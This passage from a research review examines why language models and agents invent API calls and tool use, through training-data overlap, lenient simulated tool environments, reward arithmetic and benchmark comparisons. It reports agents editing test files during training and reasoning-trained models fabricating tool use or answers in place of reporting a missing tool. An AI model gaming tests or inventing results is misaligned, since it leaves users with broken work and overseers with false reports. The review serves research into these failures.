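| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

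Ravichander and colleagues then read matching documents for five names per model. Some names were local files that a project imported from its own folder. Others were classes or functions inside another package, deprecated packages, names from programs in other languages, or packages that PyPI lists under a different name. In all these cases, the name was correct in the original text, but the model used it where it did not work.

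Spracklen and colleagues' results support part of this list. They found that 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% were packages that PyPI had once listed and later removed, so removed packages explain very few of the invented names.

The percentages in the table don't measure how many inventions the training text caused. Packages listed under a different name may be correct imports, which Churilov's method would have removed. Short or generic names will also appear in a large corpus by chance, and the study did not measure how often equally plausible names that no model had invented appear there. For Llama and GPT, the percentages could instead be too low, because their real training data may contain names that C4 and OpenWebText lack. The OLMo result is the most reliable. Of OLMo's 73 invented names, 45 were nowhere in its training data, so it must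 have put those together itself.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not cover repeated errors of this kind, because it assumes error-free training data. They note separately that base models can copy errors from their data, and that post-training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions.

No published study has traced the names that models from several companies share, though the tools to do so exist. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds word-for-word matches between OLMo's output and its full training data within seconds. Researchers could compare the 104 shared names with 104 that only one model invented and with a control group of plausible names that no model wrote, counting how often each group appears in public training data and noting how the names are used there. If shared text is the cause, the shared names should appear much more often than the other two groups, mostly as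 module names or nicknames. If they are no more common than the controls, shared naming habits would be the better explanation.

Even a clear difference would only be a correlation. To test whether the text causes the invention, researchers could extend the planted-library experiment by writing tutorials that call some of the fictional libraries by an informal name instead of their registry name. Comparing models trained with and without those tutorials would show how often the misleading name leads models to invent a package.

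## How a lenient training environment could reward invented calls

Overlapping training text can explain why models from several companies write the same wrong name. Whether a model learns to keep writing such names depends partly on what happens when it trains with tools. Many agents now train with simulated tools, because real APIs can be slow and expensive and can have side effects such as sending emails. Often a language model writes the simulated tool's replies. If that model returns plausible data for a request to a non-existent endpoint, the agent can finish the task and earn the reward.

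### From an invalid call to a changed model

Suppose an agent has to fetch a customer's unpaid invoices from an accounting service. It has a tool for searching documentation and another that can send any web request. The correct request is `GET /invoices?status=unpaid`, but the agent guesses `GET /invoices/unpaid`, which does not exist. The real service would return an error, but a lenient simulator returns three made-up invoices, and the agent passes them on to the user. The grader, usually another language model, sees a complete answer in the conversation and gives a reward of 1.

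Training then raises the probability of only the tokens that the agent wrote, including the guessed path. The made-up invoices are part of the context, so the agent does not learn to write them.

In GRPO, the size and direction of the update depend on each attempt's advantage *A*, calculated with the formula given earlier. *ToolRLA*, which trained an assistant for investment advisers, used groups of eight attempts and the population standard deviation. It then maximised the average over attempts of

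min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*).

Here *ρ* is the attempt's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a reference copy, and the clip function limits *ρ* to between 0.8 and 1.2. For an attempt with a positive advantage, raising its probability therefore stops increasing the objective once the attempt is 20% more likely than under the reference copy.

Suppose the agent tries the invoice task eight times. It guesses an endpoint in four attempts. In two others, it searches the documentation, finding the right endpoint once and running out of steps once. In the last two, it tells the user that it doesn't know the endpoint. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for anything else.

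If the simulator accepts all four guesses, five of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484, so each guess has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or about +0.77. If the simulator rejects the guesses and those attempts fail, only one attempt succeeds. The mean is then 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.331, and each guess has an advantage of about −0.38.

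Simulators can also accept some guesses and reject others. The table gives the average advantage of each behaviour for different numbers of accepted guesses.

| Guesses accepted | Guessing | Looking up | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | +0.77 | −0.26 | −1.29 |
| 2 of 4 | +0.26 | +0.26 | −0.77 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0 of 4 | −0.38 | +1.13 | −0.38 |

Looking up has a negative average in the first row because one of the two searches failed, while every guess succeeded. When two of four guesses are accepted, the agent has no reason to prefer looking up. Declining loses in every row because it earns no reward, and it loses most when the simulator accepts everything. A lenient environment would therefore discourage both looking up and declining.

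A rough calculation shows how one update could change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent guesses, looks up or declines with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. After one gradient step with an arbitrary step size of 1, each new probability is proportional to *p* × exp(*p* × average advantage), where *p* is the old probability. The probabilities become 64%, 20% and 16% if the simulator accepts every guess, and 43%, 34% and 23% if it rejects every guess. A real update changes billions of weights and also affects other tasks, so these figures show only the direction of the change.

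The four guesses might use four different paths, and each would have the same advantage. Over thousands of tasks, the agent would repeatedly practise calling without checking, but rarely with the same wrong name. In the earlier formula, leniency should therefore mainly raise *g*, the share of prompts on which the model calls without checking. It could also raise *w*, the share of those calls that are wrong, for names that recur in the training tasks.

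### When strict replies do not discourage guessing

If the agent guesses in all eight attempts at a task, a lenient environment gives every attempt 1 and a strict one gives every attempt 0. Every advantage is then zero and neither environment changes the model, so a strict environment cannot correct guessing on tasks where the agent never tries anything else. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on 2,699 tasks from real software projects, selecting tasks that another model solved in one to three of four trials. Even so, in the run that used the OpenHands harness, all eight attempts had the same result in 44.7% of groups in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last.

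An agent can also recover from a rejected guess. Suppose it tries `/invoices/unpaid`, gets an error, searches the documentation and then completes the task. If the reward depends only on the outcome, the whole attempt has a positive advantage, including the wrong call. This environment is lenient by the definition used so far, even though its error message was accurate, because it rewards an attempt that contains an invalid call. Guessing first would lower the agent's reward only if it made the agent run out of time or steps.

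*ToolRLA* closes this gap with its reward. One part of it, the correctness score, is

correctness = name score × coverage × parameter accuracy.

The name score is 0 if the attempt contains any made-up tool name and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the required tools that the agent called. An agent that calls one made-up tool and then does everything right has a correctness score of 0. If the three parts were averaged instead, the same agent would score two-thirds.

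Other parts of a reward can discourage checking, even in a strict environment. *ToolRLA* also gives up to one point for efficiency and deducts part of it for each call beyond the number in the shortest annotated solution. If that solution takes two calls, an extra documentation search halves the efficiency score. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* gives a negative reward to any attempt that calls no tools. This keeps training stable but also penalises an agent that immediately admits it cannot help.

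### How simulators handle invalid calls

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* describes Simia-RL, in which OpenAI's o4-mini model simulates the tools and grades the attempts. For airline and retail customer service, the prompt has o4-mini check that a call has the right tags and valid JSON. If the format is right, o4-mini looks for a matching result in a sample conversation, and if there is none, it generates "reasonable results" from the query parameters. The prompt has no step for rejecting calls to tools that do not exist. The grading prompt includes penalties for broken formats and policy violations but does not mention made-up tool names.

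These instructions are lenient, but o4-mini may have been stricter than its prompt required. It received the tool specifications, so it could have rejected unknown tools without being told to. The agent may also have seldom called unavailable tools, because the researchers had removed fine-tuning examples that named them. The researchers did not report how often o4-mini accepted an invalid call.

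Made-up results can be harmless if the call itself is valid. *Democratizing Tool Learning* argues that a simulated weather service does not need to give the actual weather in Seattle, as long as the agent learns to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the reply. But if the agent passes a made-up parameter and still gets a forecast, it learns the wrong interface.

Other simulators check the call before they write a reply. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye et al., 2025) uses code to check the tool name, required parameters and data types. A language model then checks rules that code cannot easily express, such as whether two fields contradict each other. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) splits the work in a similar way, and its code also rejects parameters that the tool does not have. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury et al., 2026) uses code to check for missing parameters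 and wrong types, and returns the error without running the simulator model.

*GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate the outputs of more than 20,000 tools. The training data included four kinds of faulty call: a wrong data type, a missing parameter, a parameter that does not exist, and an unsuitable value. The data had no category for calls to a tool that does not exist.

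The table shows which errors each system's code, prompt or training data covers.

| System | Wrong tool name | Parameter the tool lacks | Wrong value | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simia-RL, customer service | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Simia-RL, office tasks | Prompt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| *Democratizing Tool Learning* | Prompt | Not mentioned | Prompt | None for invalid calls |
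| Castellani and colleagues | Code | Not mentioned | Language model | 94% of 200 replies correct, valid and invalid calls together |
| Zhang and colleagues | Code | Code | Language model | 100% of syntactic errors, 63–71% of wrong values |
| Ren and colleagues | Not covered | Training examples | Training examples | 95.3% of faulty calls, all four kinds together |

The most common gap is the lack of a check for made-up parameters. Most of these systems check for missing parameters, so they would catch a made-up parameter that replaced a required one. But an agent could add a non-existent optional parameter, such as `sort_by_date`, and pass every check the paper describes. A language model might still detect it, though none of the papers with this gap reports how often that happens.

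Checks in code are dependable because they need only a list of names. Language models without special training are less reliable. In Ren and colleagues' tests, ten general models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters detected between 77% and 91% of faulty calls. A strict simulator can also miss errors. In one of Castellani and colleagues' examples, the simulator accepted an agent's request for statistics over a period that started on 31 January and ended on 1 January of the same year. Castellani and colleagues therefore used a second model to find tools that were hard to simulate, and removed about 11,600 of the 85,447 tools.

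### Invented endpoints inside valid tool calls

The detection rates for wrong tool names are weak evidence of how well checks catch the invented APIs that coding agents write. In the invoice example, the agent called a real tool that sends web requests and passed it an invented endpoint as the URL. A check of tool names and data types would accept the call, since the tool exists and the URL is a string. The same problem arises when an agent runs Python in a terminal, because an invented function is just part of the program text.

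For a simulator, an invented endpoint therefore counts as a wrong value, the kind of error that simulators detect least well. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a stock-price tool that requires a ticker such as AAPL but receives "Apple Inc." Their best helper model, GPT-4o, caught 71% of such errors, and the weakest, Qwen-2.5-7B, 63%. Those tests did not include invented URLs, which may be harder to detect because the helper would have to know the service's real endpoints. A simulator model that is missing the same facts as the agent could easily accept the agent's guess.

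In the invoice example, where half of the documentation searches succeed, looking up the endpoint would still earn more than guessing if the simulator accepted 30% of guessed endpoints. But guessing would still earn slightly more than average, because it would earn more than declining. If only a quarter of searches succeeded, guessing would earn more than looking up.

The grader can add more false successes. When Zhang and colleagues tested their grader on GPT-4o's solutions to multi-step tasks, it passed one in eight of the failed solutions, whether the tools were real or simulated. In *Democratizing Tool Learning*, a rule-based checker rejected 28% of the attempts that the grader, Qwen3-8B, had passed, although a manual review found that some of the checker's verdicts were wrong.

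Running real code closes many of these gaps, but not all. For example, an invented call in an error-handling branch will pass any test that never triggers the error. Du and colleagues found that about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected had a grader that wrongly applied the reference solution, so an attempt could pass regardless of what the agent had written. Before the researchers added safeguards, agents also edited the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%.

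Strict environments can penalize correct calls. *ToolRLA* ran its calls against a copy of the company's systems that it updated once a week. When engineers renamed a field in the real system, accuracy scores fell to zero for two days.

### Training with simulated tools and with real ones

Simia-RL includes one direct comparison between simulated and real tools. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on office tasks, then trained it with GRPO for 64 steps in either the real OfficeBench environment or a version simulated by o4-mini. OfficeBench tests whether agents can complete jobs that involve several applications, such as a spreadsheet and a calendar.

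| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with real tools | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with simulated tools | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The OfficeBench simulator had a different prompt from the customer-service one. It told o4-mini to check each action first and reject any that was not on the list or lacked a parameter, so this was not a test of leniency. The researchers suggest that the simulated tools worked better because their error messages were more helpful. For example, when a meeting clashed with a lunch break, the simulator explained the conflict, while the real environment returned a short, fixed failure message.

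The difference was also small. The published scores imply that there were 51 tasks with two applications and 55 with three, and that the agent trained with simulated tools completed about two more in the first group and three more in the second. The paper reports completed tasks but not invented calls, which could have risen or fallen in either group.

Ren and colleagues made similar comparisons and tested all their agents with real tools. For web search, the best score was 0.418 after simulated training and 0.424 after real training, and a simulated step took about a sixth as long as a real one. For a retrieval tool that the simulator had not been trained on, the score of the agent trained in simulation reached 0.34 after 40 steps and then collapsed. Switching to the real tool after 30 steps avoided the collapse, and the agent finished at 0.41, about the same as an agent trained only on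 the real tool.

The search and retrieval simulators were lenient because they wrote their results from the correct answers to the training questions, so a badly worded query could still return the right information. The collapse doesn't clearly support the hypothesis, because the search agent trained in the same way and did almost as well as its real-tool counterpart. Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulating errors.

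Their third test is closer to invented APIs because the agent rewrote code, in this case programs for graphics processors. The simulator predicted whether each program would compile, give correct results and run fast. It was wrong about compilation about 9% of the time. A program that calls a non-existent function should fail to compile, so some of these mistakes could have rewarded an invented call. After 40 steps, 8% of programs from the agent trained with the real compiler ran at least as fast as the standard version, compared with 5% for the agent trained with the simulator. Ren and colleagues did not report why the other programs failed.

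*Democratizing Tool Learning* reports a result that looks worse for simulated training. After Qwen3-8B was trained with Simia-RL, its share of correct answers on a general function-calling benchmark fell from 87.8% to 32.4% on one set of single-turn tasks and from 39.9% to 2.0% on multi-turn tasks. On airline tasks like those used in Simia-RL's training, it rose from 24% to 38%. This looks more like overspecialisation than a habit of inventing functions. The model could also have learned an output format that the benchmark did not accept, and the paper does not separate these causes.

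### Invalid calls fell in two stricter environments

Agents in stricter environments made fewer invalid calls as training went on. In *ToolRLA*, calls to made-up tools fell from about 8% to under 1%, but the system also used the other defences described earlier. GRPO probably contributed much of the fall, because the 8% was measured after fine-tuning, which had already included the examples of recovering from a wrong name. It is less clear whether the prompt's list of valid tools and the error messages were already in use when the researchers measured the 8%.

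If the prompt already contained the list of correct names, a gap in the model's memory cannot explain the 8%. The fall would then show that training can teach a model to use the names it is given. *ToolRLA* did not test agents that have to recall an endpoint from memory or decide to search for it, which is a different problem.

Du and colleagues report a similar fall for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which they trained in containers that executed its commands. During the OpenHands run, malformed tool calls fell from 1.07% to 0.15% of all calls, while the agent's steps per attempt rose from 47 to 83. If it made about one call per step, it went from one malformed call every two attempts to one every eight. The paper does not define "malformed", which could equally mean broken JSON or a made-up parameter.

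Other changes in the same run are more relevant to guessing. By the end of training, the agent opened an average of 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5 at the start, and reread a file after changing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%. The reward depended only on the final test result, with no separate reward for checking or penalty for individual bad calls. This suggests that rewarding the final result can be enough to encourage checking when mistakes make the tests fail. But there was no lenient run for comparison, so the longer attempts and extra checking might have appeared with lenient training too.

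An agent can also make hardly any invalid calls because it has stopped using tools, in which case it solves almost nothing. This happened when training went wrong in another of Du and colleagues' runs, with a different model. The agent's average attempt shrank from 19 steps to one, and it wrote its commands as ordinary text instead of running them.

### The missing comparison

Two of these papers varied how strictly the grader judged attempts and kept the rest of the training method the same. *ToolRLA* compared a correctness score that multiplied its three parts with one that added them. Tool-call errors were 15% with multiplication and 22% with addition, and agents completed 88% and 80% of tasks, respectively. Adding the parts let an agent offset a wrong tool name with good parameters, so this result fits the idea that lenient rewards teach worse calls. However, the error rate includes wrong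 values and missing calls as well as made-up names, and the test used the company's own 20 tools.

*Democratizing Tool Learning* found that strict grading can lower scores when it is introduced too early. Its grader normally begins by checking only whether the agent met the user's request, then adds further criteria as the agent improves, including one against hallucination. When the researchers applied all the criteria from the start, scores on three sets of function-calling tasks were 1.2, 1.1 and 3.3 points lower. The scores measured correct answers, so the agent trained under the strictest grading might still have invented fewer calls.

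None of these papers trains matched agents in environments that differ only in whether they accept invalid calls, then counts the calls each agent invents on real services. The hypothesis therefore rests on how GRPO works and on simulator instructions that could allow false successes. The papers do not show that such successes were common in training, or that they led an agent to invent calls to real APIs.

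As a simple first experiment, researchers could take Simia-RL's customer-service prompt and add the instruction about unlisted actions from its OfficeBench prompt. They could train one agent with the instruction and one without it, and record how often o4-mini accepted an invalid call during each agent's training. If o4-mini almost never accepted one even without the instruction, the two environments would be equally strict in practice, and the researchers would need a stronger contrast. For the final test, both agents could write requests to services neither had practised with, and the researchers could check every URL and parameter against the official specification, as Maninger and colleagues did for Asana, Google and Slack.

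## Comparing models before and after post-training

Without matched agents trained in strict and lenient environments, the next best evidence comes from testing one model at several points in its training. If the invention rate jumps between two checkpoints, the training between them is the likely cause. Many developers publish both a base model and a post-trained version of it, but differences in how the two versions handle a prompt can distort the comparison. Most published comparisons also count something other than invented APIs.

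### What base models invent

Maninger and colleagues tested 21 open base models on WAPIIBench, a web-request benchmark that presents each task in two ways. In the first, the prompt ends at `axios.`, the start of a call to a popular JavaScript library for web requests, and the model must supply the HTTP method, URL and arguments. In the second, the prompt already contains the correct method and URL, so the model supplies only the arguments.

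Between 14% and 39% of the open models' URLs were not in the specification. When the prompt supplied the right endpoint, 6% to 31% of their arguments were not accepted by that endpoint. The table gives some of the individual results.

| Model | URLs not in the specification | Arguments the endpoint does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ (16B) | 39% | 25% |
| StarCoder2 (15B) | 22% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7B) | 20% | 15% |
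| Qwen2.5-Coder (14B) | no code ran | 20% |
| Code Llama (70B) | 15% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |

The open models' rates reflect pretraining alone. GPT-4o, which had been through post-training, did better than any of them. This comparison can't show whether post-training reduces invention, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's base model and the open models differ from GPT-4o in size and data.

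In their 2026 follow-up, Maninger and colleagues added 28 tasks taken from real GitHub projects. On average, the open models solved 47% of these tasks, compared with 13% of the original synthetic ones, but they invented endpoints almost as often, in 29% of tasks compared with 31%. Both averages exclude models that produced no working code. With only 28 tasks, the real-world figure is imprecise, but it suggests that the synthetic tasks did not greatly exaggerate how often models invent endpoints.

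Even when the models were given the endpoint, 39% of their answers on the synthetic tasks contained at least one parameter that was not in the specification. Maninger and colleagues suspect that a model free to choose picks an endpoint it knows, even if it is the wrong one, whereas an endpoint it is given may be one it has hardly seen. A coding agent that edits an existing project often has to use a given endpoint too.

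### Why the output format can spoil the comparison

Maninger and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer requests, because these models don't simply continue a piece of code. They tend to open with a sentence such as "Here is your completed code" and then give a snippet, which may contain only the missing part, the starter code as well, or a rewritten version of both. A program therefore can't reliably extract the one call it needs to check.

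Even base models had this problem. In the version of the task that ended at `axios.`, Qwen2.5-Coder mostly refused to continue the starter code and Llama 3.1 skipped the method. Almost none of their code ran, so the published rate of 0% invented URLs for both models is not evidence of perfect recall. When the prompt included the endpoint, Qwen2.5-Coder's code did run, and a fifth of the 14-billion-parameter version's arguments were invalid.

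In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how much format can distort a comparison between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. They asked both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder to fill gaps in existing code. On one benchmark, the success rate of the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder fell from 64% to 11% after instruction tuning. On another, it rose from 68% to 71%, so the model had not forgotten how to program.

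The researchers read samples of 50 failures. For the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on one set of gap-filling tasks, superfluous code accounted for 42% of the base model's sampled failures and 94% of the instruction-tuned model's. The tuned model often kept writing past the end of the gap. Counting every failed answer as a hallucination would therefore have made instruction tuning appear to cause a loss of knowledge, when much of the change was in where the model stopped writing.

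*Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on gaps in code where a plausible completion would use a non-existent method, parameter, variable or import, and ran the code to confirm each error. The best model passed 84.5% of the tasks. But the study used base models from some families and instruction-tuned models from others, rather than matched pairs, so we can't tell from the scores what pretraining or post-training contributed.

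Researchers who control the prompt template can avoid most of the format problem by placing the starter code at the beginning of the tuned model's answer. Both versions then continue from the same `client.` or `axios.`, and the test measures how often a name written from memory is wrong (*w* in the earlier formula). A second test, in which the model may search, ask or decline, would measure how often it writes a call without checking (*g*). Base models are hard to test this way, so the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint is a better baseline for measuring changes in *g*.

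### Supervised fine-tuning as a third possible cause

Supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to invent APIs even if every example it imitates is correct. Suppose the examples contain calls to 1,000 methods, and the model learned only 700 of them in pretraining. The other 300 train it to write a specific name even when it has not learned the right one. When a user later asks about an unfamiliar library, the model does the same and invents a method name.

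The risk is greatest when a stronger model wrote the examples. The stronger model may skip the documentation because it can recall the method correctly, and the weaker model learns to skip it too, even though it can't reliably recall the method. In the earlier formula, *g* rises while *w* hardly changes.

Two experiments from 2024 showed that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate more, though they used trivia rather than code. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first asked a pretrained model a large set of factual questions many times to find out which answers it already knew. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave wrong answers to more of the questions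 it could previously answer, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of this decline.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that as questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved closer to the kind of answer that fine-tuning had paired with unfamiliar questions. If those fine-tuning examples had specific answers, the model made up specific answers. If the researchers had relabelled them "I don't know", the model declined to answer. This suggests that the examples most likely to cause invented APIs are the ones the model can't yet solve, and that replacing a bare API call with a documentation search in those examples could teach it to search.

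In later work on code, fine-tuning also reduced errors. Liu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which fine-tuning models on data with all invented package names removed lowered the rate of invented packages to as little as 2.66%. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 100,000 real lines from public code, each with the code before and after it. On the *Delulu* tasks, the share of answers that exactly matched the developer's line rose from 42.8% to 61.4%.

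About a third of that gain came from learning when to stop. When the researchers cut each answer to the length of the correct one, the model's score before fine-tuning rose from 42.8% to 48.8%, while its score after fine-tuning barely changed. For import lines, where the right answer is usually a package or module name, fine-tuning still raised the score from 48.8% to 65.6% with answers cut this way.

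The amount of fine-tuning could reverse the result. The exact-match score fell to 18.7% with 5,000 examples, but was 26.9% with 20,000 and 61.7% with 50,000, about the same as with the full set. A researcher who tested only the first checkpoint would have concluded that fine-tuning on correct code does great harm. Exact match also counts a different but valid line as wrong, so the low scores don't show that the model was inventing more names.

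These results are compatible with the trivia experiments. Erfanian and colleagues made only one training pass over their data, which resembles the early stopping that protected the model in Gekhman and colleagues' study. The examples in Erfanian and colleagues' data also included the surrounding code, so the model could often copy a name instead of recalling it. Neither condition holds when developers fine-tune an agent repeatedly on demonstrations full of API calls written from memory.

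A difference between a base model and a finished agent isn't necessarily due to reinforcement learning. If the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning already guesses APIs as often as the finished agent, the fine-tuning examples are the more likely source of the habit. Lenient rewards in reinforcement learning could then at most have preserved it.

### *The Reasoning Trap*

Yin and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning. Their test uses 296 tools, with two prompts for each. One is the no-tool prompt described earlier, and the other gives the model a single tool that can't do the job, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both cases, the correct response is to say that the necessary tool is missing. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, judges whether the answer contains anything made up.

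The two matched versions, one that reasons before each call and one that calls tools directly, both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yin and colleagues trained them on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require several tool calls. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning version: an added instruction to use only tools provided in the prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

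| Model | Made something up, no tool | Made something up, unsuitable tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After direct tool training | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After think-then-act training | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Think-then-act, with the added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Think-then-act, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

After think-then-act training, the model was much worse at noticing that it had no tools, but its abilities had not declined in general. Its scores on two tests of following instructions fell by less than 3 points, and its score on an independent test of tool use over several turns rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

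In the run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made-up tool use rose with both kinds of prompt. Yin and colleagues show the rise only as a curve, so its size is hard to compare with the other runs. They conclude that the increase is most closely associated with strengthening a model's reasoning, not with reinforcement learning in general.

### Does reasoning explain the rise?

The two tool-training runs differ in more than reasoning. The reasoning version also learned the tasks much better, with its reward rising by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the direct version. If made-up tool use had risen as much per unit of reward as it did in the direct version, a gain of 0.23 would have taken it from 34.8% to about 60% with no tool available, and from 54.7% to about 89% with an unsuitable one. On this rough calculation, the reward gap could explain three quarters of the rise with an unsuitable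 tool, but less than half of the rise with no tool.

The DPO result also supports this. Among the four differently trained models in the table, the higher a model's reward, the more often it made up tool use on both tests. The DPO model still reasons before it acts, yet it falls between the direct version and the full reasoning version on both measures. Perhaps the more firmly training has taught a model to complete tool tasks, the less often it admits that it can't. Four models are too few to be sure, but Yin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so they could compare the direct and full reasoning versions at the same reward. If the reasoning version already made up far more tool use when its reward was 0.28, their conclusion would be much stronger.

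The effect of direct tool training, without reasoning, is also uncertain and might be small or zero. The rise from 34.8% to 41.4% is about 20 of 296 answers. It is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, which is about 8 points if the two sets of answers are independent. The rise from 54.7% to 63.6% is only slightly larger than its margin.

The training tasks offer another explanation. Yin and colleagues describe each SynTool task as supplying exactly the tools needed to solve it, so no task lacks a suitable tool. The model therefore never earned reward for reporting a missing tool, and calling a tool was always correct. Similarly, every GSM8K problem has an answer, and a model scores nothing if it doesn't give one.

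This explanation differs from leniency. SynTool's environment is deterministic and produces the correct answer when the model makes the right calls, so a strict environment could teach the same habit if all its tasks were solvable. If this explanation is right, stopping an agent from guessing would require developers not only to make invalid calls fail but also to include tasks on which the best response is to search, ask or decline. But the missing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the direct version trained on the same data and changed far less.

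### What the test counts

The paper's main example of a prompt with no tools is a request for the current time in a village. But the prompts for this test name the missing tool, according to its appendix, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", so these are induced cases. The prompts with an unsuitable tool only describe the task, which makes them the better test of spontaneous invention.

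The system prompt in the second test instructs the model to call functions if needed and to keep calling them until it has the final answer, but doesn't cover what to do when none of the tools fits. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 99.7% of these prompts before any reasoning training, which left almost no room for an increase. A model can also fail by calling the irrelevant tool it was given, so a 100% failure rate would not mean that it invented a tool every time.

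The judge's rules also define hallucination broadly, covering calls to a missing tool, direct answers to the question, and attempts to write the tool. A direct answer that makes up a restaurant's address is a serious error, but it involves no tool call. Writing a small program to do the job might even be helpful. The published rates combine these behaviours, and separate counts would show which of them reinforcement learning had increased.

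The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through Alibaba's post-training, including reinforcement learning, although the paper sometimes calls it a base model. Its 34.8% therefore results from both pretraining and a first round of post-training, and the experiment measures only what a second round added.

Most importantly, the test covers only unavailable tool calls. The prompt lists every tool, so the model can detect that the right one is missing without recalling rare names. That makes the test a fairly clean measure of a model's tendency to act without the means to do so, which is close to *g*. It does not measure *w*. A model that became this reckless would probably invent more functions in libraries it has learned poorly, but Yin and colleagues did not test it on library code.

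### Distilled models and the thinking switch

The effect can occur without reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues also tested pairs of models in which one version reasons at length and the other does not.

| Pair | No tool available | Only an unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: instruct, then distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% / 74.3% | 54.7% / 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: instruct, then distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% / 96.3% | 99.7% / 100% |
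| Qwen3-8B: thinking off, then on | 4.1% / 5.4% | 36.2% / 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B: thinking off, then on | 5.1% / 8.8% | 46.6% / 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507): instruct, then thinking | 3.4% / 29.4% | 24.0% / 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (2507): instruct, then thinking | 3.7% / 6.1% | 23.3% / 30.7% |
| DeepSeek: V3, then R1 | 10.8% / 17.6% | 33.8% / 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2: instruct, then thinking | 1.0% / 4.4% | 15.5% / 21.3% |

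The reasoning version did worse in every pair, which is strong evidence that the association is real. The distilled models learned through supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so that stage can produce high rates by itself. However, DeepSeek made the smaller one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and the other from the Llama base model, rather than from the instruct models they are compared with. Neither starting model had the instruct models' training in conversation and tool use, which could account for part of the gap.

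Turning Qwen3's thinking on or off is a cleaner comparison because the weights stay the same. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's rate rose by 21 points when the model had an unsuitable tool, but by only about 1 point when it had none. Qwen3-32B's rate rose by about 4 points in both cases. Reasoning before answering therefore has some effect, but much less than the 55-point jump that followed think-then-act training. If Qwen2.5-7B resembles Qwen3 in this respect, most of that jump came from changes that training made to the model.

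The large recent models had error rates between 1% and 18% when they had no tools, far below the rate for the 7-billion-parameter research model. The 90.2% figure therefore does not represent commercial agents. Even the best of the large models failed in 15.5% of cases when given an unsuitable tool, so models seem more likely to make errors with an unsuitable tool than with none.

On factual questions, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found a change in the same direction in several pairs, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Its pairs also mix reinforcement learning with distillation. *HalluWorld* (2026), which asks models about a small simulated world whose true state is known, found that the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on overall error rates. GPT-5.5's rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% to 8.1%, although its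 errors about causes rose more, from 19.7% to 27.1%.

The limited evidence on code suggests the opposite. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), in a version updated to include DeepSeek-R1, found that R1 hallucinated less in generated code than the other models it examined, and attributed this to more advanced training. However, the study's categories cover many errors besides invented names, and it did not compare R1 with a checkpoint from before R1's reinforcement learning. Still, R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on missing tools but did well on code, so the two kinds of error may not rise and fall together.

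### What changed inside the model

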